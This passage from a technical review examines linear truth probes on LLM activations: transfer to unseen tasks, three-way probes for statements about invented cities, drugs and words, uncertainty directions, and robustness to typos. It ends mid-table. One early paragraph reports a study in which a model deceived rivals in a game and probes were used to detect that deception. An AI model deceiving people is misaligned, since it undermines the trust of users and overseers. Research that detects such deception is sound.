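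Azizian and colleagues found some support for the second. A single probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as a probe made by summing the weights of seven separate probes, and slightly worse than each task's own probe.

A set left out of the training data gives a better test, because a general feature should still work there, while a sum of separate features might not. The joint probe on Llama-3.3-70B was trained on examples from every set it was tested on. Jayabahu did try a new task, in which the model had to infer the secret bit by comparing two quantities. Probes fitted on both allies and rivals in the original game fell to an AUROC as low as 0.282 on the new task, while probes refitted to it reached 1.000. The model deceived rivals on only about a quarter of the new trials, so its behaviour had changed as well as the task.

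Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test with unseen tasks in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, with correct and incorrect answers in each. They trained probes on 41 and tested them on the other eight, which involve three types of task absent from training: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The probes read selected attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in Llama-2-7b-chat.

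| Method | Average accuracy on the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TruthfulQA only | 54.4% |
| Difference in means, TruthfulQA only | 50.7% |
| Logistic regression, 41 datasets | 69.2% |
| Difference in means, 41 datasets | 70.5% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |
| Finetuning the whole model on the 41 datasets | 77.7% |

The variety of the training data mattered much more than its quantity. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, and accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more types of task. The difference-in-means probe reached 77.1% on Mistral-7B. These results favour a shared feature, because we wouldn't expect a sum of 41 unrelated directions to work on a new type of task. The results may differ from Azizian's partly because Liu and colleagues used many more datasets, and partly because most of the wrong answers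 in their data were not the model's own mistakes.

The shared feature need not be truth, however. For many datasets without ready-made wrong answers, including TriviaQA, GPT-4 wrote convincing false ones. A probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4's style in the training data and then detected it in the test data. The sentence-completion datasets avoid this problem because they include their own wrong answers, and the difference-in-means probe scored between 60% and 73% on them. But their task is to choose the more plausible continuation of a text, so the probe may have detected plausibility rather than truth.

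## Statements that are neither true nor false

A two-class probe must score every statement, including statements about events after the model's training and about cities that do not exist. A training set that contains only true and false statements about real things does not determine what those scores should be, so researchers have tried adding a third class.

### A third answer for contrast-consistent search

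The 2023 workshop paper *Does It Know?* proposed uncertainty-detecting CCS (UCCS), which sorts statements into true, false and uncertain, again without labels. Ordinary CCS penalises undecided answers, so a three-way loss has to allow them but still penalise a probe that classifies every statement as uncertain.

The paper reports that UCCS works as a selective classifier, which leaves some questions unanswered. Across a range of models and tasks, the probe was more accurate when the statements it classified as uncertain were excluded. For example, suppose a probe gets 70 of 100 questions right. If it skips 20 questions, of which it would have got only 8 right, its accuracy on the other 80 is 62/80, or about 78%.

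Such a gain means that the third class contains questions on which the probe does badly, but the model itself may or may not be uncertain about them. Excluding questions with scores near 0.5 might produce a similar gain for an ordinary probe.

To test for uncertainty more directly, the paper introduced Temporally Measured Events (TYMES), a small dataset of true and falsified facts from news articles, each with a date. Researchers can select events that happened after a given model's training cutoff, which the model cannot have read about. The same event can fall after one model's cutoff and before another's, so researchers can keep the wording fixed and change only what the model could have learned.

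However, a model can judge some statements about events after its training cutoff. A model trained on text up to 2023 could have read that Paris would host the 2024 Olympics, and some falsified facts may be implausible enough to reject without checking. A good probe would be confident about these statements, but researchers can't identify them from dates alone.

### Three assumptions about truth probes

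Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue for a third class on more general grounds. They reject three assumptions that they find in most work on truth probes:

- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, so the probability of a statement is always one minus the probability of its negation.
- The labels that people give to statements match what the model has learned, and a probe's score measures the model's confidence.
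- The last token carries the information about truth.

In one example, a binary probe correctly classified a statement about a city as false at the full stop, but more text followed, and at the final question mark the probe gave 0.95 for true. Someone monitoring ordinary text does not know in advance where each claim ends.

Some statements that count as neither true nor false still fit on a single axis from false to true, which complicates the objection to using one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call a statement true if the model's knowledge gives it a probability at or above some threshold, false if it gives the negation a probability at or above another threshold, and neither if both probabilities fall short. If both thresholds are 0.7, a statement such as "the number of stars is even" is neither for a model that gives 0.5 to it and 0.5 to its negation. But the two probabilities add up to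 one, and the statement lies exactly halfway between false and true.

By this definition, a single axis can represent statements that are neither true nor false. Evidence for a separate third signal has to come from the geometry of the activations, for example if the activations for these statements lie off the line between those for false and true statements.

### Invented cities, drugs and words

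Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets, with about equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in each.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | A neither statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging |

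Nobody outside the companies that train these models knows exactly which facts are missing from the training data. The "neither" statements therefore use invented names, which a model is very unlikely to have learned anything about. A program counts how often each short run of letters follows another in real names, then strings letters together with the same frequencies to make names that look roughly like real ones.

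The researchers removed any name that turned out to exist. Of 500 invented cities, 310 were missing from a large geographical database, and a web search found no close matches for 219 of those. They then paired the names at random, so every statement that is neither true nor false contains two invented names, such as a city and a country.

They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven were base models and nine were chat models, including two Llama models with extra medical training.

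### A probe that reads every token

The new probe is called sAwMIL, short for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. "Multiple-instance" means that the training label belongs to a whole group of items, here all the tokens of a statement, and that only some of the items need to match it. Training a detector of true statements takes three stages:

- Fit a linear classifier to all the tokens. It should reject every token of a false or neither statement. For a true statement, the average over the tokens only has to be as high as if one token counted as true and the others did not. With ten tokens scored 1 or −1, that average is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8.
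- Score every token of the true statements with this classifier. Label a token positive if it is among the highest-scoring ones and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Label all the others negative.
- Discard the grouping and fit an ordinary linear classifier to the individual tokens with their new labels.

The researchers mark where each training statement becomes complete, so the probe does not find the important tokens entirely by itself. They repeat the procedure to train one detector for false statements and another for statements that are neither true nor false, each against the other two classes. A final step converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to one.

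### Conformal prediction

The probe doesn't always give the most probable label. It uses conformal prediction, a method that turns a classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. The researchers set aside about a fifth of the labelled statements for calibration and measure how badly the probe's probabilities fit each correct label:

misfit = [1 − (probability of the label − highest probability of any other label)]/2

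The misfit is 0 if the label has a probability of 1, and 1 if another label does. For a new statement, the prediction set includes every label whose misfit would not be unusually high for a correct label. At the 90% level, with 19 calibration statements, a label is included if two or more of the 19 misfits are at least as high as its own.

Suppose the three highest calibration misfits are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45. A label then stays in the set if its misfit is at most 0.60.

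| Probabilities (true, false, neither) | Misfit of "true" | Misfit of "false" | Misfit of "neither" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | true |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.63 | true, false |

The probe outputs "true" in the first row and abstains in the second. It also abstains if the set is empty. The set in the second row would be empty if the probe had done better on the calibration statements and the cutoff were 0.40 instead of 0.60.

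The prediction set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new statements resemble the calibration ones, so the guarantee does not extend to a new topic. The correct label here is the one people assigned. When a set contains two labels, the probe's output is not enough to predict which one a person would give. This is different from the model being uncertain, so conformal prediction does not remove the mismatch between labels and knowledge that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to.

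Their own labels have the same problem. Half of the 1,400 real cities are a random sample of places with at least 30,000 inhabitants, and a small model may contain no information about some of them. If a probe puts a true statement about such a city in the "neither" class, that may accurately reflect what the model contains, but it counts as an error.

The researchers also asked the models directly, using a multiple-choice question with options for "neither true nor false". The chat version of Mistral-7B put 97% of the statements about invented drugs in the neither class, along with 49% of the true statements about real drugs and 85% of the false ones. The answers about real drugs count as errors, though the model may lack the information to classify some of those statements.

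### What two-way probes do with invented names

The comparison includes several binary probes trained only on true and false statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added conformal prediction to these probes, and counted a statement as neither true nor false unless its prediction set contained exactly one of the two labels. If the probes measured truth, they should have classified most statements about invented cities as neither. The table shows how the difference-in-means probe classified them. In each case, the same probe correctly classified roughly nine in ten statements about real cities.

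| Model | Called true | Called false | Called neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 34% | 55% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, chat | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 34% | 23% | 42% |

The base version of Gemma mostly gives "false" and the chat version mostly "true". This is probably because the probe's weights were never fitted to anything like these names. It seems less likely that chat training taught the model that Staakess is in Marbate. Suppose activations have one number for truth and another for how strange the names are, and the second number is 0 for every real statement. Probes with weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) then give identical scores to each real statement. But an invented statement at (0, 3) gets 1.5 from the first probe and −1.5 from the second, so the first confidently classifies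 it as true and the second as false.

Some of the confident verdicts may also be defensible. Bertrand Russell argued that "The present king of France is bald" is false because France has no king, while Peter Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. On Russell's view, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is false, and its negation can be read as true. For most models, the probe's confident verdicts on definitions of invented words split fairly evenly between true and false. This would happen if the probe classified the affirmative statements as false and the negated ones as true, but the percentages combine the two kinds of statement, so they don't show whether it did.

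### Transfer between the three topics

The researchers measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares predicted and correct labels across all three classes. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The next table shows how well probes trained on one dataset did on the other two, averaged over the 16 models. All the probes read the last token, except in the first sAwMIL row, which does not depend on the choice of token. The second sAwMIL row gives results without abstentions.

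| Probe | Trained on cities | Trained on medicine | Trained on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, leaving out abstentions | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| sAwMIL, labelling every statement | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary three-way classifier | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

The headline comparison favours sAwMIL, but sAwMIL's score leaves out the statements on which it abstained, while the binary probes' abstentions count as answers of "neither". When sAwMIL has to label every statement, it does only slightly better than an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same three classes. On new statements from its own training topic, it does slightly worse than that classifier, scoring 0.96, 0.79 and 0.87 on the three datasets, compared with about 0.97, 0.82 and 0.89.

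Most of the advantage over the binary probes therefore comes from including "neither" statements in the training set. The binary probes' training data contained no invented names, so their failure is weak evidence that a single direction cannot accommodate them. None of the methods fits a single direction to all three classes with the "neither" statements in the middle, which would have been a fairer test.

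Reading every token helps when nobody marks the end of the claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also had each probe score all the tokens and take the label with the highest score. Transfer scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.40 for the ordinary three-way classifier and to almost 0 for the difference-in-means probe, but hardly changed for sAwMIL.

A single score for three classes can also obscure which distinctions transferred. Given the proportions of the three classes, a probe that identified every invented name but chose at random between true and false would score about 0.42 on cities, 0.30 on medicine and 0.55 on words.

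| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicine | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicine | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

These are sAwMIL's scores when it labels every statement. The 0.90 for transfer from words to cities is far above 0.42, so this probe must also separate true from false. The 0.63 for transfer from cities to words is much weaker evidence of this, since a probe could get most of that score just by recognising invented words. The scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer for each test.

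Probes on chat models transferred better than those on base models, with averages of 0.77 and 0.68. Gemma-7B was an exception.

### Are truth and falsehood opposites?

The main evidence against a single axis is the angle between sAwMIL's directions for true and false statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that these directions would have a cosine similarity of −1 if truth and falsehood were exact opposites, but the actual cosines are less negative. They also report the effective rank of the two directions, which would be 1 if both lay on one line and 2 if they were perpendicular and equally long. It is 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the ordinary three-way classifier. They conclude that models represent truth and falsehood as related concepts rather than as opposite ends of one axis.

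However, this result could arise even if the model had a perfect truth axis. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for truth and one for how strange the names are.

| Group | Activation | Direction that separates it from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | (1.5, −0.87) |
| False | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, −0.87) |
| Invented names | (0, 1.73) | (0, 1.73) |

True and false statements are exact opposites here, but the detector for each also has to reject the invented names, so both detectors' directions tilt away from those names. The cosine between the two directions is −0.5. Under the usual entropy-based definition, two directions of equal length at this angle have an effective rank of 1.93.

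The match with the published figure is partly luck, since real activations are messier. But any third group that a linear classifier can recognise will tilt the directions in this way, even one unrelated to truth, such as cake recipes. Without a third group, a detector of true statements and a detector of false ones would be the same classifier with opposite signs, and the cosine would be −1 by definition.

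SAwMIL's detectors also have to reject the unfinished parts of sentences, such as "The city of Riga is in". This gives the two directions something else in common, which may explain why they are less opposed than the ordinary classifier's. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead take the weaker opposition as a sign that the better probe is closer to how the model represents truth.

A linear classifier can distinguish activations for invented names from those for real ones, so the geometry supports a third signal in that sense. This does not show that truth and falsehood lie on separate axes. A more direct test would draw a line from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, and check where real statements that the model is unsure about fall. If they fall near the middle of the line while invented names lie off to one side, the third signal concerns the names.

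### Steering with the three-way probe

To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers shifted the activation at the end of an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", once towards "true" and once away from it. They then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length.

If the log-probability of "Latvia" rises by 0.6 in one direction and falls by 0.4 in the other, the difference is 1.0. If the difference for the random ending is 0.4, the effect specific to the correct ending is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Dividing this effect by the unexplained spread makes it comparable between models.

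| Direction | Average effect | Significant effects, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, true statements | 0.439 | 41 |
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 0.411 | 40 |
| Ordinary three-way classifier, true statements | 0.334 | 34 |
| Difference in means | 0.155 | 24 |

The 48 cases are the combinations of 16 models and three datasets, and the figures are for the larger of two shift sizes. The gap between the first two rows is too small to matter, since their confidence intervals (0.357 to 0.520 and 0.332 to 0.491) largely overlap. The binary classifier of Bürger and colleagues therefore finds a direction that affects the output about as much as sAwMIL's does, although it is much worse at recognising statements that are neither true nor false.

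The averages reflect the size of the effect but not its sign, so a push towards "true" that made "Latvia" less likely would count as much as one that made it more likely. The experiment therefore shows that the directions influence correct endings differently from random ones, but the averages don't show that a push towards "true" promotes correct answers.

The difference in means works poorly here, although it was the most effective direction in Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment. They shifted the activations of complete statements, but here the shift comes before the statement is complete. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves say that there is no truth value to represent at that point.

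The experiment also has little bearing on the third class, because the researchers did not steer with the direction for statements that are neither true nor false. If that direction represented missing knowledge, shifting activations along it might make a model more likely to output "I don't know".

### Missing knowledge or strange names?

All the statements labelled "neither" contain invented names, and none of the true or false ones do. A detector that responds when the model has no information about the subject would therefore get the same score as one that responds to unfamiliar strings of letters. The invented names imitate common letter patterns, which makes the second kind of detection harder but does not rule it out. Distinguishing the two requires relabelling tests and controls for letter patterns.

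Statements about real but obscure subjects would help to separate missing knowledge from strange-looking names. A detector of missing knowledge should respond to a statement about a real town with an ordinary name if the model has never learned which country the town is in, but not to a strange-looking name that the model has learned well. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names only approximate gaps in a model's knowledge. They suggest using facts from after the training cutoff, as TYMES does, or texts that reflect people's uncertainty.

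### Several kinds of uncertainty

Even a detector of missing knowledge might not pick up every kind of uncertainty. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) studied nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 16 datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics, programming and common sense. They had each model answer the questions and trained linear classifiers to predict, from the activations before the answer, whether it would be right. They call the directions these classifiers learned "uncertainty directions".

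At each dataset's best layer, these classifiers usually classified 60% to 80% of new questions from the same dataset correctly. Most did little better than chance on other datasets, and most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular. Some related tasks were exceptions. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, directions from each of three sets of mathematics problems worked on the other two, and directions from factual questions also transferred to some extent.

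Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several distinct kinds of uncertainty. Their evidence does not rule out a direction that works on all the datasets, as was also the case with separate truth directions. Wrong answers also don't always come from uncertainty. A model can be confident about a popular misconception, or make a mistake in a calculation it can normally do.

Still, the different directions have some connection with the models' self-reports. When Cohen and colleagues asked three of the models whether they knew the answers, the accuracy of these self-reports correlated with the accuracy of the classifiers at 0.38 to 0.45.

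They also report that larger models do not represent uncertainty better, but that instruction tuning helps, as does adding an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and training the model to use it. The gains look less consistent in the best-layer accuracy averaged over all 16 datasets.

| Model | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning | 69% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction tuning | 72% | 72% |
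| Mistral-7B, "I don't know" token | 69% | 67% |

Directions also transferred better between datasets after either kind of training, which is the more interesting effect for a three-way probe. Training a model to decline many kinds of questions might give it a more general signal for missing knowledge. Chat models also gave better transfer in the experiments with invented names, which fits this idea. However, those scores combine how well the probe recognised "neither" statements with how well it recognised true and false ones.

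### Wording with two readings

Statements about invented names, such as Staakess and Marbate, test how a probe handles things the model knows nothing about. A probe that works perfectly on them could still give an arbitrary answer to "Georgia borders Russia", which is ambiguous even though the model may have all the facts about both the country and the US state.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad deliberately used simple statements whose truth does not depend on context, so their results do not cover this case. None of the other truth-probe experiments described above tests it directly, though the CCS experiment on pairs of answers joined by "or" came closest by accident. The organisers of UncertaiNLP (2025), a workshop on uncertainty in language processing, observed that most research still assumes that ambiguities can and must be resolved.

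A direct test would be to give the model "Georgia borders Russia" after a paragraph about the Caucasus, after a paragraph about Atlanta, and on its own. If the probe gave a high score after the first paragraph and a low one after the second, the model would have represented both readings correctly. The score for the sentence on its own would then show whether the model had settled on one reading. A score near 0.5 would be harder to interpret, because the model might be holding both readings or might not have chosen either.

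## Unfamiliar wording and invented subjects

A statement can be unfamiliar to a model because of its wording, as in "The c,ity o,f Rig,a is ,in La,tvia", which garbles a well-known fact, or because of its subject, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names invented places. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests altered wording, and *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares invented subjects with fictional ones. Both teams conclude that unfamiliar material makes a model's truth judgements less stable, but other explanations fit much of their evidence.

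### Familiar facts in unfamiliar wording

Haller and colleagues started with Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements and question-and-answer pairs from MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. They altered the text in five ways, all of which should preserve the meaning except negation.

| Alteration | Details |
|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random characters changed, deleted or inserted |
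| Stray punctuation | A mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
| Word order | In Latvia, the city of Riga is |
| Translation | Machine translation into French and Spanish |
| Negation | "Not" added and the label reversed |

They trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. In a transfer test, the probe is not retrained, so it can fail just because the truth direction has changed. When a retrained probe fails, the more likely reason is that it cannot extract enough information about truth from the token and layer it reads.

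To measure how unfamiliar each version was, the team used perplexity, which is high when a model finds the text hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)].

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. If a typo cuts the last probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20. Unlike most companies' models, the OLMo models have public training data, so perplexity could be compared with how often word sequences appear in it. Versions with higher perplexity tended to contain rarer sequences, with a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and frequency.

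The experiment covered ten Llama, OLMo and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Haller and colleagues used a linear probe and a non-linear probe (a small neural network). They also asked each model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the unaltered simple statements and got worse as perplexity rose. The team summarised each decline as the slope of a line relating AUROC to average perplexity.

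| Model | Simple statements, non-linear probe | Simple statements, linear probe | Simple statements, model's verdict | MMLU, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 | −1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
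| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 | +0.29 |

These slopes show the direction of the change better than its size. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with one predictor, a slope standardised in the usual way is a correlation and cannot be below −1. A slope of −1.76 therefore does not correspond to a known loss of AUROC. The slopes are also hard to compare between models, because the same edits may raise one model's perplexity much more than another's, and a larger rise makes the slope flatter for the same loss of AUROC. The Gemma models show little or no decline, so it is too strong to conclude that truth representations degrade in every model.

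Comparing methods within one model is safer, because the perplexities are the same for each method. On Llama-3.1-70B, the non-linear probe's score fell about four times as fast as that of the model's own verdicts on simple statements, and it also fell faster on the other three datasets. If both scores started near 1, the model could still correctly classify many altered statements that the probe could not. At least some of the information would then have survived the edits, and the probe would have been relying on the wrong features of the model's activations.

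The choice of layer may be one reason. Haller and colleagues picked the best of six layers on unaltered text and used the same layer for the altered versions. A model may need more layers to work out what a misspelt word means, so the best layer for altered text may be a later one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, none of the six candidates fell between layer 28 and the last eight layers.

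Negation had no effect on either probe's AUROC. Haller and colleagues infer that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements because of how they were trained, and that the activations did encode whether those statements were true. This agrees with Bürger and colleagues' finding that one direction can work for both affirmative and negated statements.

Translating the statements barely changed their perplexity but reduced AUROC more than the other alterations did, which does not fit an explanation based on perplexity. The models may know fewer facts in French and Spanish, or the machine translation may have introduced errors. In either case, low perplexity does not guarantee that a probe will work.

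Differences between MMLU topics are also hard to attribute to familiarity. World, European and US history had low perplexities and initial AUROCs above 0.80, but their slopes were among the steepest, at about −2. Electrical engineering had a much higher perplexity and a slope of only −0.20, but its initial AUROC was only 0.64, which left little room to fall. The history questions were also more than ten times as long as those on anatomy, and Haller and colleagues note that very long questions tended to have steeper slopes.

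### Do the edits make statements harder to understand?

A random edit can change a statement's meaning. Changing one letter can turn "Iran" into "Iraq", while the statement keeps its original label. More often, the edit produces a non-word that the model has to interpret from context. The context helps in "The city of Rgia is in Latvia", but not in "The city of Rgia is in Peru". If the model doesn't recognise the city, its activations don't encode whether the statement is true, so the low score doesn't reflect a flaw in the probe.

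The decline need not come from a fault in the model's knowledge either. Someone who cannot read a smudged sentence may still know the fact it states. Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to particular wording, but the same decline would occur if models failed to parse the unfamiliar wording.

Other research shows that typos do make models worse at ordinary tasks. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as the number of typos increased. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), models lost accuracy on questions they had answered correctly without typos, and larger models lost less. The effect depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that a Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from about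 40% to 27% at the highest noise level, while 10% noise hardly affected its judgements of whether one sentence follows from another.

A model that writes out its reasoning can repair the text before answering. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) inserted extra characters into mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B first wrote out a clean version of the problem in 67% of its responses, though sometimes with mistakes. When the typos were very heavy, it could not reconstruct the words. A probe at the last token of a statement reads the activations before the model can do any of this rewriting.

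Haller and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from performance by selecting MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. The non-linear probe's slope was −0.67 on these questions and −0.53 on the full set used for the comparison, so the probe still degraded when the model knew the answer. But the model had answered the unaltered questions, and it may not have understood the altered ones.

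A better control would be to fit a probe for something other than truth, such as which country a statement mentions, to the same altered text. If that probe also failed, the edits would have damaged the model's processing of the text in general. If it still worked, the damage would be more specific to truth. Another test would be to have the model correct each statement and then run the truth probe on the corrected version.

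Paraphrases are a more natural test because they change the wording without corrupting the text. Haller and colleagues left them out because it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that are unusual enough but keep the meaning. Two later studies tested frozen probes on paraphrases, and their results differ sharply.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an "honesty direction" on TruthfulQA questions in models finetuned on wrong answers. Its AUROC fell from almost 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 held-out questions that were reworded by substituting words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers lost only 7.2% of its performance on paraphrased answers to new questions. But the paraphrases only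 added a phrase such as "Simply put" before the answer and left its key words unchanged, so the small loss is weak evidence that a probe can handle real changes in wording. The large drop in the first paper may be specific to models finetuned to be wrong.

### Retraction rates

Dies and colleagues kept the sentence forms simple and changed the subjects. They reused the statements about cities, medicine and word definitions from the three-way probe experiments, including the ones with invented names, and added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "Snozzberry is a type of berry". They labelled both the invented and the fictional statements "neither", because neither kind has a truth value in the real world. However, a model has probably read about Bikini Bottom but not about the invented name Staakess.

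The experiment has three steps:

- Train a probe to separate true statements from all others, and record which held-out true statements it accepts. Dies and colleagues call these the model's beliefs.
- Relabel one group of neither statements as true, and train a new probe on the same activations.
- Count the accepted true statements that the new probe rejects. These are the retractions.

The retraction rate is the fraction of statements accepted by the original probe that the new probe rejects. If the original probe accepted 1,000 true statements and the new probe rejects 300 of them, the rate is 0.30.

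The idea comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that rational beliefs should survive small, justified changes in the evidence. Dies and colleagues expected that treating familiar fiction as true would disturb a model's other beliefs less than treating invented statements as true.

Real and invented names may also differ in their letter patterns, so the team made two sets of invented statements, one matching the letter-pair frequencies of the real statements and the other matching those of the fictional ones. The second set should behave like the fictional statements if letter patterns caused the effect, and like the first set if familiarity did.

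In a further condition, called noise, the team relabelled random vectors as true. These vectors had the same average and spread as real activations in each dimension, but were not produced from any text. This condition measures how much a probe changes when its training data include meaningless points labelled "true".

To check that the fiction was familiar to the models, Dies and colleagues measured the average probability each model assigned to the tokens of the place, disease or definition at the end of a statement. The results for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B follow.

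| Statements | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.104 |
| False | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.101 |
| Fictional | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.033 |
| Invented, real letter patterns | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

True and false statements get almost the same scores, so the score measures familiarity with a name rather than with a fact. For example, "Republic" is easy to predict after "the Dominican", even if the city is in Indonesia. Fictional cities also score high partly because many are set in real places, such as Rhode Island. Fictional diseases score much closer to invented ones, so medicine is a weaker test of familiarity.

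### Small effects on probes

Across 21 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median retraction rates for the main probe, sAwMIL, were below 0.08 in every condition. The table gives the rates calculated from the pooled counts for all the models.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, real letter patterns | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.051 |
| Invented, fictional letter patterns | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.057 |
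| Fictional | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| Fictional, only if true in the story | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.049 |
| Noise | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.048 |

The two invented sets give similar results, so letter patterns seem to matter little. But the table hardly supports familiarity as the explanation. Invented statements caused more retractions than fiction for medicine, about the same number for words, and fewer for cities. Noise, which consists of random vectors, caused as many retractions as invented statements for medicine and more than twice as many for cities, so the retractions can't depend much on whether the model recognises a name.

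An earlier version of the study, which covered 16 of the 21 models, reported a much larger effect. When the team relabelled invented statements about words, the probes retracted 3,233 true statements. The current version covers all 21 models but reports only 522. Adding models cannot reduce a total, so the drop must come from changes to the data or the analysis. The original figure probably did not reflect a stable property of the models.

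The type of probe matters even more. With a difference-in-means probe, relabelling the noise produced retraction rates of 0.40 for cities, 0.54 for medicine and 0.79 for words. Dies and colleagues attribute these rates to the probe, whose direction depends entirely on the group averages, rather than to real instability in the models.

That argument also applies to the main probe. Relabelling does not change the model or its activations, so every retraction comes from a change in the classifier. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for truth and one for how unfamiliar the names are, and each probe accepts a statement if its score is above 0.

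| Statement | Activation | Original probe, weights (1, −0.5) | New probe, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical true statement | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Typical false statement | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Invented statement | (0, 3) | −1.5 | 3 |
| Less clear true statement | (0.4, −0.5) | 0.65 | −0.1 |

Both probes fit their labels perfectly, but the new one has to accept the invented statement, which tilts its direction. The last statement therefore counts as a retraction even though its activation has not changed. A retraction rate measures how far a classifier has to move to include another group, which depends on where that group lies in the activations. This is useful information about geometry, but it does not show that the model has become less sure. Refitting caused the same problem in Jayabahu's comparison of prompts.

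Testing the model's beliefs would require changing the model or its input while keeping the probe fixed. For example, one could finetune a model to accept that Staakess is in Marbate, then check whether the old probe still classifies "Riga is in Latvia" as true. If the probe now classified many such facts as false, the instability would be in the model.

Dies and colleagues also grouped similar activations and asked Claude Sonnet 4 what distinguished the retracted statements from stable ones nearby. The themes included rare words, definitions that are only roughly right, and places that share a name, such as Lima in Ohio. The instructions suggested looking for ambiguity, rarity and technical language, so it is not surprising that Claude reported these themes. A link with ambiguity is still plausible, because ambiguous statements could lie near the boundary and change sides easily.

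### Larger effects on answers

In a parallel test, Dies and colleagues put 100 of the relabelled statements into the prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. A retraction here is a statement that the model called true without the added statements but not with them. This test does change the model's input, so we learn more about its behaviour from the results.

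The median retraction rates for the models' answers ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 across topics and conditions, much higher than for the probes on their activations. Only the answers had rates above 0.5. Invented statements often caused the most retractions, more than fiction or a list of true statements about other topics. This order stayed much the same when the team used 20 or 50 statements or compared the results with a prompt that already contained true statements.

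The published counts for the earlier set of 16 models show how large the difference was.

| Statements added to the prompt | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
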